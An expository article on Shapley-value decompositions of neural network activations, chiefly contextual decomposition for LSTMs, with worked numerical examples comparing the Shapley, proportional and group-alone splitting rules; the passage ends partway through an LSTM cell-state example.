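# Shapley-value decompositions of neural network activations into contributions from groups of inputs

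## What does it mean to divide an activation among groups of inputs?

Shapley-value decompositions of neural network activations are methods for explaining why a network gave a particular output. The user picks a group of inputs, such as the words of a phrase or a patch of pixels, and the method splits each number the network computes into two parts, one for the chosen group and one for everything else. The rule for splitting comes from the Shapley value, a formula from economics for sharing the proceeds of joint work. The best-known method of this kind is contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a memory from each word to the next.

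A network mixes its inputs as it computes an activation, and nothing inside it corresponds to a division of that activation among groups of inputs. There is more than one defensible way to make such a division.

### Units, activations and logits

A neural network consists of small computing units in layers. A unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

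$$h = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b\Big).$$

$h$ is the unit's activation on that input. The constant $b$ is the intercept, which many papers call the "bias", and it belongs to no input. The function $f$ is the activation function. ReLU returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and GELU is similar but smooth. The sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1.

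Units in the first layer take in the raw inputs, and units in later layers take in the activations of the previous layer. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class or word the network might choose. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

If $f$ left its argument unchanged, the unit would be linear and easy to divide. The share of input $i$ would be $w_i x_i$, with the intercept left over as a constant. Adding or removing that input would change the output by exactly $w_i x_i$ whatever the other inputs were, so a group's share would be the sum of its members' shares. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners already debug linear models' predictions by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. In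 *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead measure the share from the feature's average, as $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. The model is just as easy to divide this way, provided the constant also includes each weight times its feature's average.

A ReLU unit with no intercept and two inputs whose weighted values are 3 and −2 outputs 1, the sum of those values. The first input alone would give 3 and the second alone would give 0, so their separate outputs add up to 3 rather than 1. The first input's share is 1 if we measure how much the output falls when that input is removed from the pair, but 3 if we measure how much the output rises when it is added while no other inputs are present. An input's contribution therefore depends on which other inputs are already there, and any rule for dividing the output has to specify how to handle that dependence.

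### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory deals with the same difficulty among people. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines a game as a finite set $N$ of players and a function $v$. A coalition is any set $S$ of players, and its worth $v(S)$ is what those players can obtain together without the rest. The question is how to divide $v(N)$, the worth of all the players together, among them.

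Suppose the players are two groups of inputs, A and B, and the worth of a coalition is some score that the network produces when only those groups are present. Let the score be 0 with neither group, 4 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 7 with both. The groups can join in two orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 − 0 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| B, then A | 7 − 1 = 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
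| Average | 5 | 2 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 7 because in each order the steps lead from 0 to 7.

With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders. If $P_i^\pi$ stands for the players who come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

Many orders put the same set of players in front of $i$, so it saves work to collect them. A given set $S$ can line up in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after. This gives the subset form:

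$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For two players the sum has only two terms, each with weight one half:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A \text{ and } B) - v(B)\big].$$

A's value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. Most of the arithmetic in contextual decomposition is a version of this calculation. The Shapley value has no separate term for a joint effect, so it splits the effect equally between the two groups. In the example, the groups together score 7, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, 4 and 1, so each group receives 1 in addition to its own score.

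### The axioms and what Shapley proved

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable compromise among several. The case for it rests on a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In the usual modern statement there are four requirements on a rule for dividing the worth of a game:

- Completeness (economists say "efficiency"): the shares add up to the worth of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
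- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if a third game's worth is the sum of the worths of two others, its shares are the sums of their shares.

Serrano illustrates the second and third with a parliament of 100 seats that decides by simple majority. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. No one-seat party can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so each of them is a null player and gets 0. Any two of the other three parties make a majority, so the party with 5 seats has the same effect on coalitions as the parties with 46, and each of the three gets a third.

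Shapley proved that the average given above is the only rule that meets the requirements for every game. This sketch of the proof follows *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024). It starts with simple games in which a coalition is worth $c$ if it contains every member of a fixed set $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null and get 0. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness each gets $c$ divided by the size of $T$. Every game in which the empty coalition is worth 0 can be written as a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes its shares too. The worked example is the sum of a game worth 4 to A alone, a game worth 1 to B alone and a game worth 2 to the pair, which they split equally. A therefore gets 4 + 1 and B gets 1 + 1.

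The number of axioms varies by source. Shapley mentions three in his introduction to *A value for n-person games* (reprinted 2009). In *Shapley value*, Sobolev's first axiom covers both completeness and null players by requiring that if a set of players produces all the worth, their shares add up to that worth.

Serrano regards additivity as the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical convenience, and cites a 1985 theorem by Young that does without it. Young kept completeness and symmetry and required only that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same share in both. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets these conditions. Additivity is still useful for neural networks because a logit is a weighted sum of the activations below it. As long as the players and the meaning of "absent" stay the same, dividing each activation and taking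 the weighted sum of the shares gives the same answer as dividing the logit directly.

### Inputs as players

Applying Shapley values to a network requires choosing the players and defining the value of a coalition. Often the players are single inputs and the value is based on the model's output. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, a software library for analysing language models, gives an example with DistilRoBERTa, a compact transformer that fills in masked words. The input is "The athletes above Barbara" followed by a masked verb. The library divides the logit of "approve", and separately that of "approves", into one contribution for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one for the network's intercepts. The division shows that the model wrongly scores "approves" higher because "athletes" contributes too little towards the plural to outweigh what the other tokens contribute against it.

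A player can be a group of inputs instead of a single input. Natural groups are phrases in text and patches of neighbouring pixels in images. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) replace single features with groups of features in the Shapley formula. The result keeps all the Shapley properties because it is an ordinary Shapley value with fewer players. The subset form of the formula has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each of $n$ players, so going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms per player by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. If one group is a player and all the other inputs together are the second, there are only four coalitions. However, a group's value is generally not the sum of the values its members would have received individually.

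Players can also be numbers inside the network. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) works through a single ReLU unit with weighted inputs −1, 4 and −3 and an intercept of −1 that is present from the start. With all three inputs the sum is −1, so the output is 0. Averaging each input's contribution over the six possible orders gives −1/6 for the first, 4/3 for the second and −7/6 for the third. These shares add up to 0, as completeness requires. The second input alone would have switched the unit on, and the third cancels most of its contribution, so inputs can have nonzero shares even when the unit is inactive.

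We also have to define what it means for an input to be absent. A network needs a number in every input slot, so we replace absent inputs with values from a baseline input, $x'$. The worth of a coalition $S$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their values from $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of each word. Inside a hidden layer, the simplest convention is to leave the absent part out of the sum, which amounts to setting it to zero.

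With a baseline, the value of the empty coalition can be nonzero. For example, the sigmoid of 0 is one half. Completeness then means that the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, which is how *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) states it.

Shapley's theorem singles out one division for a given function $v$, but $v$ depends on the convention for treating inputs as absent, so the same network and input can have different divisions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the conventions in use give very different results, and they argue that the uniqueness theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer any one of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that every method of this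 type rests on assumptions and that a score is meaningful only together with those assumptions.

### Dividing a hidden activation and dividing the output

"The contribution of this phrase" could mean two different things. One is the phrase's Shapley value in a game whose worth is the network's final output. Computing it takes four runs of the whole network: with the phrase and its context both present, with each alone, and with neither. This calculation uses only the final outputs, so the hidden activations never need to be divided.

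Contextual decomposition works from the inside. Murdoch and colleagues write the vector of hidden activations after word $t$ as

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where the relevant part $\beta_t$ is what comes from the phrase alone and the remainder $\gamma_t$ is what involves anything else, including interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. They compute this split anew at each step from the split at the step before. At the end the logits are $W h_T$, where $W$ is the matrix of output weights, and because this last operation is linear it divides itself into $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$. The entry of $W\beta_T$ for a class is the phrase's score for that class.

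For example, suppose the last hidden layer has two units with activations 2 and −1, and the relevant parts of these are 1.5 and −0.2. If a logit gives the units weights 2 and 1, the logit is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The phrase's score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the remainder is 0.2. The score is taken before the softmax so that it and the remainder add up to the logit. A probability depends on all the logits at once, so splitting it would need a further rule. Murdoch and colleagues say that the score can be read like a coefficient in logistic regression, the standard linear model for predicting a class.

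Before that last layer, the players at an LSTM's gates (units that control how much of the memory to keep, update or pass on) are the terms inside a single activation function, not words. These terms are the current word's contribution, the relevant part and the remainder carried over from the previous step, and the intercept. The method computes Shapley values for each of these small games and chains the results together. The chained result need not be the Shapley value for the whole network, so *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats it as an approximation to a phrase's effect on the output. That $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the activation is no evidence that the approximation is accurate, since for any $\beta$ we can choose a $\gamma$ that makes up the difference.

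In exchange, the inside view gives a score for the phrase at every layer and time step from a single pass through the network.

### Other ways of scoring inputs

Several other methods serve as points of comparison for contextual decomposition, and the toy game above helps to place them.

Gradient scoring uses the rate at which the output changes with each input, usually multiplied by the input's value, in place of a linear model's coefficient times feature value. This score depends only on how the function behaves near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the counterexample $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient and the score are both 0, although $x$ is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

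Leave-one-out scoring replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in the log-probability of the answer. Murdoch and colleagues take it from work that includes *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). It uses only the "added last" half of the two-player formula. In the game where A alone is worth 4, B alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 7, it would give A a score of 6 and B a score of 3, which add up to 9 instead of 7.

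Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's output as a function of its input. These scores are complete.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gives each feature its Shapley value in a game where the worth of a coalition of features is the model's expected output given those features' values. The exact expectations are hard to compute, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

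Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients attribute all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

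## How is the output of one activation function divided?

Contextual decomposition works through a network one operation at a time. A weighted sum needs no special rule, since each part of the input produces its own part of the sum, but an activation function does need one. Its argument is a sum of a few terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$ whose sources we know. At an LSTM gate these are the current word, the relevant part and the remainder from the previous step, and the intercept. Murdoch and colleagues therefore look for a way to write

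$$\tanh\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\tanh}(y_i),$$

where $L_{\tanh}(y_k)$ is term $k$'s share of the output. The sigmoid has its own version, $L_\sigma$. Activations come in vectors, and the method divides each entry separately.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose the terms have a natural order, as the words of a sentence do. We can then add them one at a time and credit each with the change it causes:

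$$L'_{\tanh}(y_k) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} y_j\Big).$$

The shares form a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the final output and the starting value, $\tanh(0) = 0$. Murdoch had used this kind of sum in earlier work with Arthur Szlam.

The shares depend on the order in which the terms are added. In the ReLU unit from the previous section, the shares of the terms 3 and −2 are 3 and −2, respectively, if the 3 is added first, but 1 and 0 if the −2 is added first.

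At an LSTM gate there is no obvious order among the current word, the relevant part and the remainder, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all $N!$ orders. For any activation function $f$ with $f(0) = 0$,

$$L_f(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_k^\pi} y_j\Big) - f\Big(\sum_{j \in P_k^\pi} y_j\Big)\Big],$$

where $P_k^\pi$ is again the set of terms that come before term $k$ in the order $\pi$. With two terms this becomes

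$$L_f(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y_1) - f(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y_1 + y_2) - f(y_2)\big].$$

For the ReLU with 3 and −2, the averages are 2 and −1.

This is the two-player Shapley formula from the previous section. The players are the terms, and the value of a coalition is $f$ applied to the sum of its members. The formula gives exact Shapley values for a single activation function. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an approximation, but it is approximate only when the shares from many functions are chained together.

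If the two terms in a ReLU's input have the same sign, they have no joint effect, so positive terms keep their full value and negative terms get 0. If one term is positive, $p$, and the other is negative, $-n$, the negative term lowers the output by $\min(p, n)$. The Shapley rule splits that loss equally, so the positive term gets $p - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(p,n)$ and the negative term gets $-\tfrac{1}{2}\min(p,n)$.

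Murdoch and colleagues call the procedure "linearizing" the activation function. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, find this term slightly confusing because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear, so they call the activation functions "factorised" instead.

The notation $L(y_k)$ can also mislead, because the value depends on all the other terms as well as on $y_k$. In a tanh, a term of 2 gets 0.964 by itself, 1.166 next to a term of −0.5, and 0.744 next to a term of 0.5. This happens because tanh is steep near zero and almost flat beyond 2. A second term of 0.5 covers some of the steep stretch, so the 2 adds less, while a second term of −0.5 moves the starting point down, so the 2 crosses more of it. A share therefore belongs to one activation on one input, and we cannot reuse it as a fixed weight for other inputs.

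### The number of terms

Contextual decomposition keeps $N$ small by scoring one input group at a time. Everything outside the group goes into a single remainder, however long the text is. An LSTM gate has at most the four terms listed above, and the tanh that the LSTM applies to its memory has two, a relevant part and a remainder. Four terms have 24 possible orders, but the subset form of the Shapley formula needs the function's value for only $2^4 = 16$ subsets.

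The alternative is to make every word a player and find all the shares in one pass. With $N$ words, this requires evaluating $2^N$ coalitions for every unit at every step, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a million for twenty. diagnnose, the software library behind the DistilRoBERTa example in the previous section, supports both methods. Its two-part mode needs a separate pass through the network for each word or group to be scored. Its many-part mode needs only one pass, but according to the documentation, exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible beyond ten features. For longer inputs, the library can average over a random sample of orders, and a larger sample gives a less variable estimate.

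How we combine terms before dividing also affects the result. Jumelet and colleagues first add the current word to the relevant part if it belongs to the chosen group, and to the remainder if it does not, which leaves three terms at a gate. Suppose a tanh receives 1 from the current word, 1 from the relevant part and −0.5 from the remainder. If these are three separate players, each term of 1 gets 0.589, for a total of 1.179 when summed before rounding. If the two terms of 1 are added first, the resulting term of 2 gets 1.166. The difference is small here, but it shows that two versions of contextual decomposition can both use the Shapley rule and give a phrase different scores.

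### Dividing in proportion

A much cheaper rule divides the output in proportion to the terms. Writing $s$ for their sum, it gives term $k$ the share

$$y_k \cdot \frac{f(s) - f(0)}{s}.$$

We can derive this rule from integrated gradients, with the terms as the inputs and zero as the baseline for each of them. When the terms have covered a fraction $\alpha$ of the straight line from the baseline, their sum is $\alpha s$. Since the function depends only on the sum, its rate of change is the same for every term, namely $f'(\alpha s)$. Term $k$ therefore gets

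$$y_k \int_0^1 f'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = y_k \cdot \frac{f(s) - f(0)}{s}.$$

If the terms cancel exactly, so that $s = 0$, the integral is $f'(0)$ and the share is $y_k f'(0)$.

Economists call this division the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that come in arbitrarily small amounts. The ordinary Shapley rule adds each term whole. If every term is instead cut into many equal slivers, and each sliver is a player, then in a random order about the same fraction of each term will have joined at any moment, so the terms grow together as they do along the straight line.

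The proportional rule also appears in DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards from a network's output to its inputs and compares each activation with its value on a baseline input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output from the baseline by the change in the sum, then multiplies each term's change by that ratio. If every term is zero at the baseline, the result is the formula above. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes Rescale as a "one-partition" approximation to the Shapley value. Rescale puts all the terms into one set, whose Shapley value is the whole change in output because there is no other player, and then divides that change in proportion to the terms.

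For a ReLU, the proportional rule leaves each term unchanged if the unit is active, since $f(s)/s = 1$. If the unit is inactive, the rule sets every term to 0.

### The same inputs under three rules

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, use a third rule for ReLU when they extend contextual decomposition to image networks. The chosen group gets what the function would return for its part alone, and the remainder gets whatever is left:

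$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta).$$

The table compares the three rules. The first term in the last column is the chosen group. The tanh rows apply the same idea to tanh.

| Function and terms | Output | Shapley | Proportional | Group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU: 3 and −2 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 |
| ReLU: 2 and −3 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
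| tanh: 2 and −0.5 | 0.905 | 1.166 and −0.260 | 1.207 and −0.302 | 0.964 and −0.059 |
| tanh: 10 and −9.9 | 0.100 | 1.050 and −0.950 | 9.967 and −9.867 | 1.000 and −0.900 |

Each pair of shares adds up to the output, apart from rounding.

The rules differ most sharply on the inactive ReLU with terms 2 and −3. Along the straight line from zero, the sum falls steadily from 0 to −1, so the unit never switches on and the proportional rule assigns zero to both terms. The Shapley rule also considers the order in which the 2 is added first, raising the output to 2 before the −3 brings it back to 0. Two zeros are a sensible answer if we want to know what flowed through the unit on this input, but they hide the second term's suppression of the first, which matters if we want to know what the first would have done alone. A drawback of the Shapley rule is that the inactive unit passes a relevant part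 of 1 and a remainder of −1 to the next layer, and these cancel only if every later step keeps them together.

The proportional rule has the weakness that its shares can be much larger than any output of the activation function. In the tanh example with terms 10 and −9.9, the sum is only 0.1, where tanh is nearly a straight line, so the rule passes both terms on at almost full size. The first share is then close to 10, although tanh stays between −1 and 1. With two terms, a Shapley share is always below 1.5 in size, however large the terms are. The first half of the formula takes the difference between tanh of a term and 0, which is less than 1 in size. The second half takes the difference between two values of tanh, which is less than 2, and the share is the average of the two differences. This bound is an advantage in a recurrent network, which applies the same functions again at every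 word.

For the ReLU with inputs 3 and −2, the group-alone rule gives the same shares as the proportional rule when the user names the 3 as the group. If the user names the −2 instead, the proportional and Shapley shares do not change, but the group-alone rule gives the −2 a share of 0 and the remainder a share of 1.

### Grouping terms by sign

DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, lies between the proportional rule and the full Shapley calculation. It sums the positive terms into one player and the negative terms into another, applies the two-player Shapley formula, and divides each player's share among its terms in proportion to their size.

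Take a ReLU with terms 3, 1 and −2, whose output is 2. The positive player has a total of 4 and the negative player has −2, which takes 2 off the output. Splitting that loss equally gives the positive player 3 and the negative player −1. The 3 and the 1 divide their joint share of 3 in the ratio 3 to 1:

| Rule | Term 3 | Term 1 | Term −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
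| Shapley, three players | 2.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

RevealCancel comes much closer to the three-player Shapley values than the proportional rule does, and it needs only four coalitions however many terms there are. It does well here because the main joint effect in a ReLU is cancellation between positive and negative terms. With two terms of opposite sign, it is identical to the Shapley rule.

RevealCancel does less well when terms of the same sign together push the activation function close to its limit. In a tanh with terms 2 and 0.5, both terms are positive, so RevealCancel treats them as one player and divides the output of 0.987 in proportion, giving 0.789 and 0.197. The Shapley shares are 0.744 and 0.242. The smaller term adds little after the larger one has used up much of the range, but it gets more credit under the Shapley rule because in half of the orders it is added first, where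 tanh is steepest.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* calls RevealCancel a two-partition approximation and notes that we could sort the terms into more sets or use a threshold other than zero. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of sets. Contextual decomposition with a single remainder also has very few players, but it sorts terms by where they came from rather than by sign. This makes it suitable for scoring a phrase, since a phrase usually contributes positive terms to some units and negative terms to others.

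Li and Cui take another route for ReLU units with many inputs. When a random number of inputs has joined in random order, the partial sum has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that we can calculate directly:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i y_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_i y_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big)^2.$$

Here the $y_i$ are the weighted inputs, and the intercept $b$ is present from the start. Li and Cui approximate the Shapley value of input $k$ by

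$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu + b}{\sigma}\Big)\Big(y_k + \frac{b}{n}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $\Phi$ estimates how often the unit is active while inputs are still joining. It can be well above zero even if the unit is inactive once they have all joined.

We can test the formula on the unit from the previous section, with weighted inputs −1, 4 and −3 and an intercept of −1. The exact Shapley values are −0.17, 1.33 and −1.17. The approximation gives −0.42, 1.16 and −1.05. It gets the signs and the order right, but its shares add up to −0.32, whereas the output is 0.

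Every input has the same factor $\Phi$. When Li and Cui pass a unit's score back to its inputs, they rescale the shares to add up to that score, so the factor cancels. This leaves the proportional rule with an equal part of the intercept added to each input. For this purpose, an approximation that starts from the Shapley value is therefore very close to the proportional rule, which ignores the order in which inputs join.

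### Where the intercept goes

The intercept is one of the terms inside the activation function, and it affects how much the other terms contribute. We can treat it like any other player and average over all its positions, or we can put it first in every order. Murdoch and colleagues put it first because they "saw improvements" when they did.

Putting the intercept first means that the other terms start from $f(b)$ instead of $f(0)$, and the intercept always gets $f(b) - f(0)$, whatever the other terms are. A good reason to do this is that the intercept is present on every input, so the network never processes the words without it.

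Jumelet and colleagues object that a fixed first position makes the intercept's share independent of the size of the other terms and gives it a relatively large contribution. They average over all positions. Consider a tanh with an intercept of 1 and one other term of 2, whose output is 0.995:

| Position of the intercept | Intercept's share | Other term's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0.762 | 0.233 |
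| Averaged over both positions | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Putting the intercept first assigns most of the output to a constant that is the same for every sentence, while averaging over orderings assigns most of it to the input.

Averaging over the two orders can also increase the intercept's share. If the other term is −0.5, the intercept gets 0.762 when it comes first and 0.843 on average, because when it comes second it raises the sum from −0.5 to 0.5, across the steepest part of tanh. The objection of Jumelet and colleagues therefore applies mainly when the intercept and the other terms have the same sign. They report that changing the convention altered their numbers but not their qualitative conclusions, which a later section discusses.

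Both conventions give exact Shapley values, but for different games. One game treats the intercept as a player, and the other includes it before any player joins. The Shapley axioms don't determine which convention to use.

### The sigmoid's value at zero

ReLU, GELU and tanh all return 0 when their argument is 0, but the sigmoid returns $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Shapley shares add up to the output minus the baseline output, so the sigmoid's shares add up to $\sigma(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the sigmoid. For the shares to add up to the sigmoid's full output, one of them must include the extra $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

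The undistributed amount, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, is large for a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a gate has a relevant part of 1, a remainder of −1 and no intercept. The Shapley shares are 0.231 and −0.231, which cancel, so the entire output of 0.5 is undistributed.

Murdoch and colleagues write the sigmoid as a sum of shares with nothing left over, but they say only that $L_\sigma$ can be "analogously derived". The released code of diagnnose explicitly adds the function's value at zero, which is one half for the sigmoid, to one designated part, by default the first. When the library adds a quantity it has not decomposed to one it has, the undecomposed quantity also goes to that part. In diagnnose's many-part mode, the first part holds the contributions of the model's intercepts, so by default the sigmoid's one half is counted with the intercepts and not attributed to any word.

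Keeping the half with the intercept or listing it separately is easier to defend than giving it to an input group. Otherwise, a group that contributed 0 to the sum would receive a share of one half, which would violate the null-player axiom.

The choice still affects a phrase's score later in the computation, because gates multiply other quantities. When an LSTM's forget gate multiplies the memory, Murdoch and colleagues count the relevant memory times the intercept's share of the gate as relevant, and the relevant memory times the remainder's share as part of the remainder. Assigning the half to the intercept therefore keeps half of the relevant memory in the phrase's score at each step, whatever the gate's other shares are, while assigning it to the remainder would remove that amount from the score.

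### Why the Shapley rule was dropped for ReLU

Singh and colleagues began with the Shapley rule but found that its scores did not work well on deep image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then adopted the group-alone rule for ReLU and divided the intercepts of the convolutional layers between the relevant part and the remainder.

The evidence for both changes consists of heat maps for individual images, made with VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. According to Singh and colleagues, the new ReLU rule stops scores from becoming "unrealistically large" in areas that should not influence the decision, and dividing the intercepts reduces noise. The two changes made little difference in their smaller networks for handwritten digits and film reviews.

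Negative relevant parts are a more likely source of the Shapley rule's larger scores than positive ones. For a positive relevant part, the Shapley share is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(p,n)$, which is never larger than the group-alone share. But if the relevant part is −2 and the remainder is 3, the Shapley rule passes on −1, while the group-alone rule passes on 0. The next layer multiplies that −1 by weights of either sign, so it can become a positive contribution, and this can happen again at every layer. Under the group-alone rule, the relevant part follows almost the same calculation as a run of the network on the chosen patch alone, differing only in the treatment of intercepts and of pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in each neighbourhood. This keeps the scores on the scale of activations that the network could plausibly produce.

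The heat maps are weak evidence that the new scores are more accurate. People judge which areas "should" influence a decision by looking at the photograph, but a network may well use the background. For example, Singh and colleagues' own method indicates that VGG-16 relies partly on a hockey player's skates to recognise a puck. A rule that removes large scores from unexpected areas could also remove accurate ones.

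By Shapley's theorem, any rule that differs from the average over orders violates at least one of the axioms. The group-alone rule uses only the half of the two-player formula in which the group arrives first. It is still additive, and it still gives 0 to a group that never changes the output. Which axioms it violates depends on how we use the scores.

For one group and its remainder, the rule satisfies completeness, because the remainder is defined by subtraction, but it doesn't satisfy symmetry. For a tanh with two equal terms of 1, it gives 0.762 to the term we call the group and 0.202 to the other. For a ReLU with only two parts, equal parts get equal shares, because parts with the same sign have no joint effect. But the division still depends on which part we call the group, as the example with 3 and −2 showed.

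If we instead score several groups in turn and compare them, the groups are treated equally again, because each is placed first when it is scored. But completeness fails. With terms 3 and −2, the group scores are 3 and 0, which sum to 3 although the output is 1. The negative term's score doesn't reflect that it lowers the output. More generally, the relevant part that leaves a ReLU under this rule is never negative, so a patch that acts only by suppressing a unit contributes nothing to its own score through that unit. The suppression appears in the remainder, mixed with everything else.

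## How is the division carried through a recurrent network?

An LSTM applies activation functions to sums and also multiplies activations by one another. When both factors contain contributions from the chosen phrase and from the rest of the text, their product includes cross-terms that belong to neither side alone. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes these interactions as fundamental to contextual decomposition. Contextual decomposition uses the Shapley rule for the activation functions but sorts the cross-terms by a separate convention.

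### The LSTM's update

After reading word $t$, an LSTM holds two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ is its memory. The hidden state $h_t$ goes to the next step and, at the end of the text, to the output layer. The word itself enters as a vector $x_t$, and the network combines it with the previous hidden state in four ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
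o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)
\end{aligned}$$

The $W$s and $V$s are matrices of weights and the $b$s are intercepts. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The vector $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content that may enter the memory. The two states then follow from

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

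where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of an entry of the old memory, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate the network adds to it. The output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state.

### One step with numbers

Splitting the hidden state into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$ also requires splitting the cell state into $c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$. Suppose an LSTM has a single unit, so that every quantity is one number. Its previous cell state is 0.5, split into a relevant part of 0.8 and a remainder of −0.3, and the current word belongs to the phrase.

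To save space, this example adds the current word to the relevant part before dividing, as Jumelet and colleagues do, and puts the intercept first in every ordering. The table lists terms and shares for the phrase, the remainder and the intercept, in that sequence.

| Function | Terms | Shares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate (sigmoid) | 1, −2, 2 | 0.151, −0.301, 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Input gate (sigmoid) | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.451, 0.098, 0.269 | 0.818 |
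| Candidate (tanh) | 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.704, −0.260, 0.462 | 0.905 |

In the forget gate, for example, the intercept gets $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, which includes the sigmoid's value at zero. If the phrase's term is added next, the sum rises from 2 to 3 and the sigmoid rises by 0.072. If it is added last, the sum rises from 0 to 1 and the sigmoid rises by 0.231. The phrase gets the average, 0.151.

The ordinary update gives a new memory of 0.731 × 0.5 + 0.818 × 0.905 = 1.106. To divide that number, we replace each factor by its shares and multiply out. The forget gate has three shares and the old memory has two parts, which makes six cross-terms:

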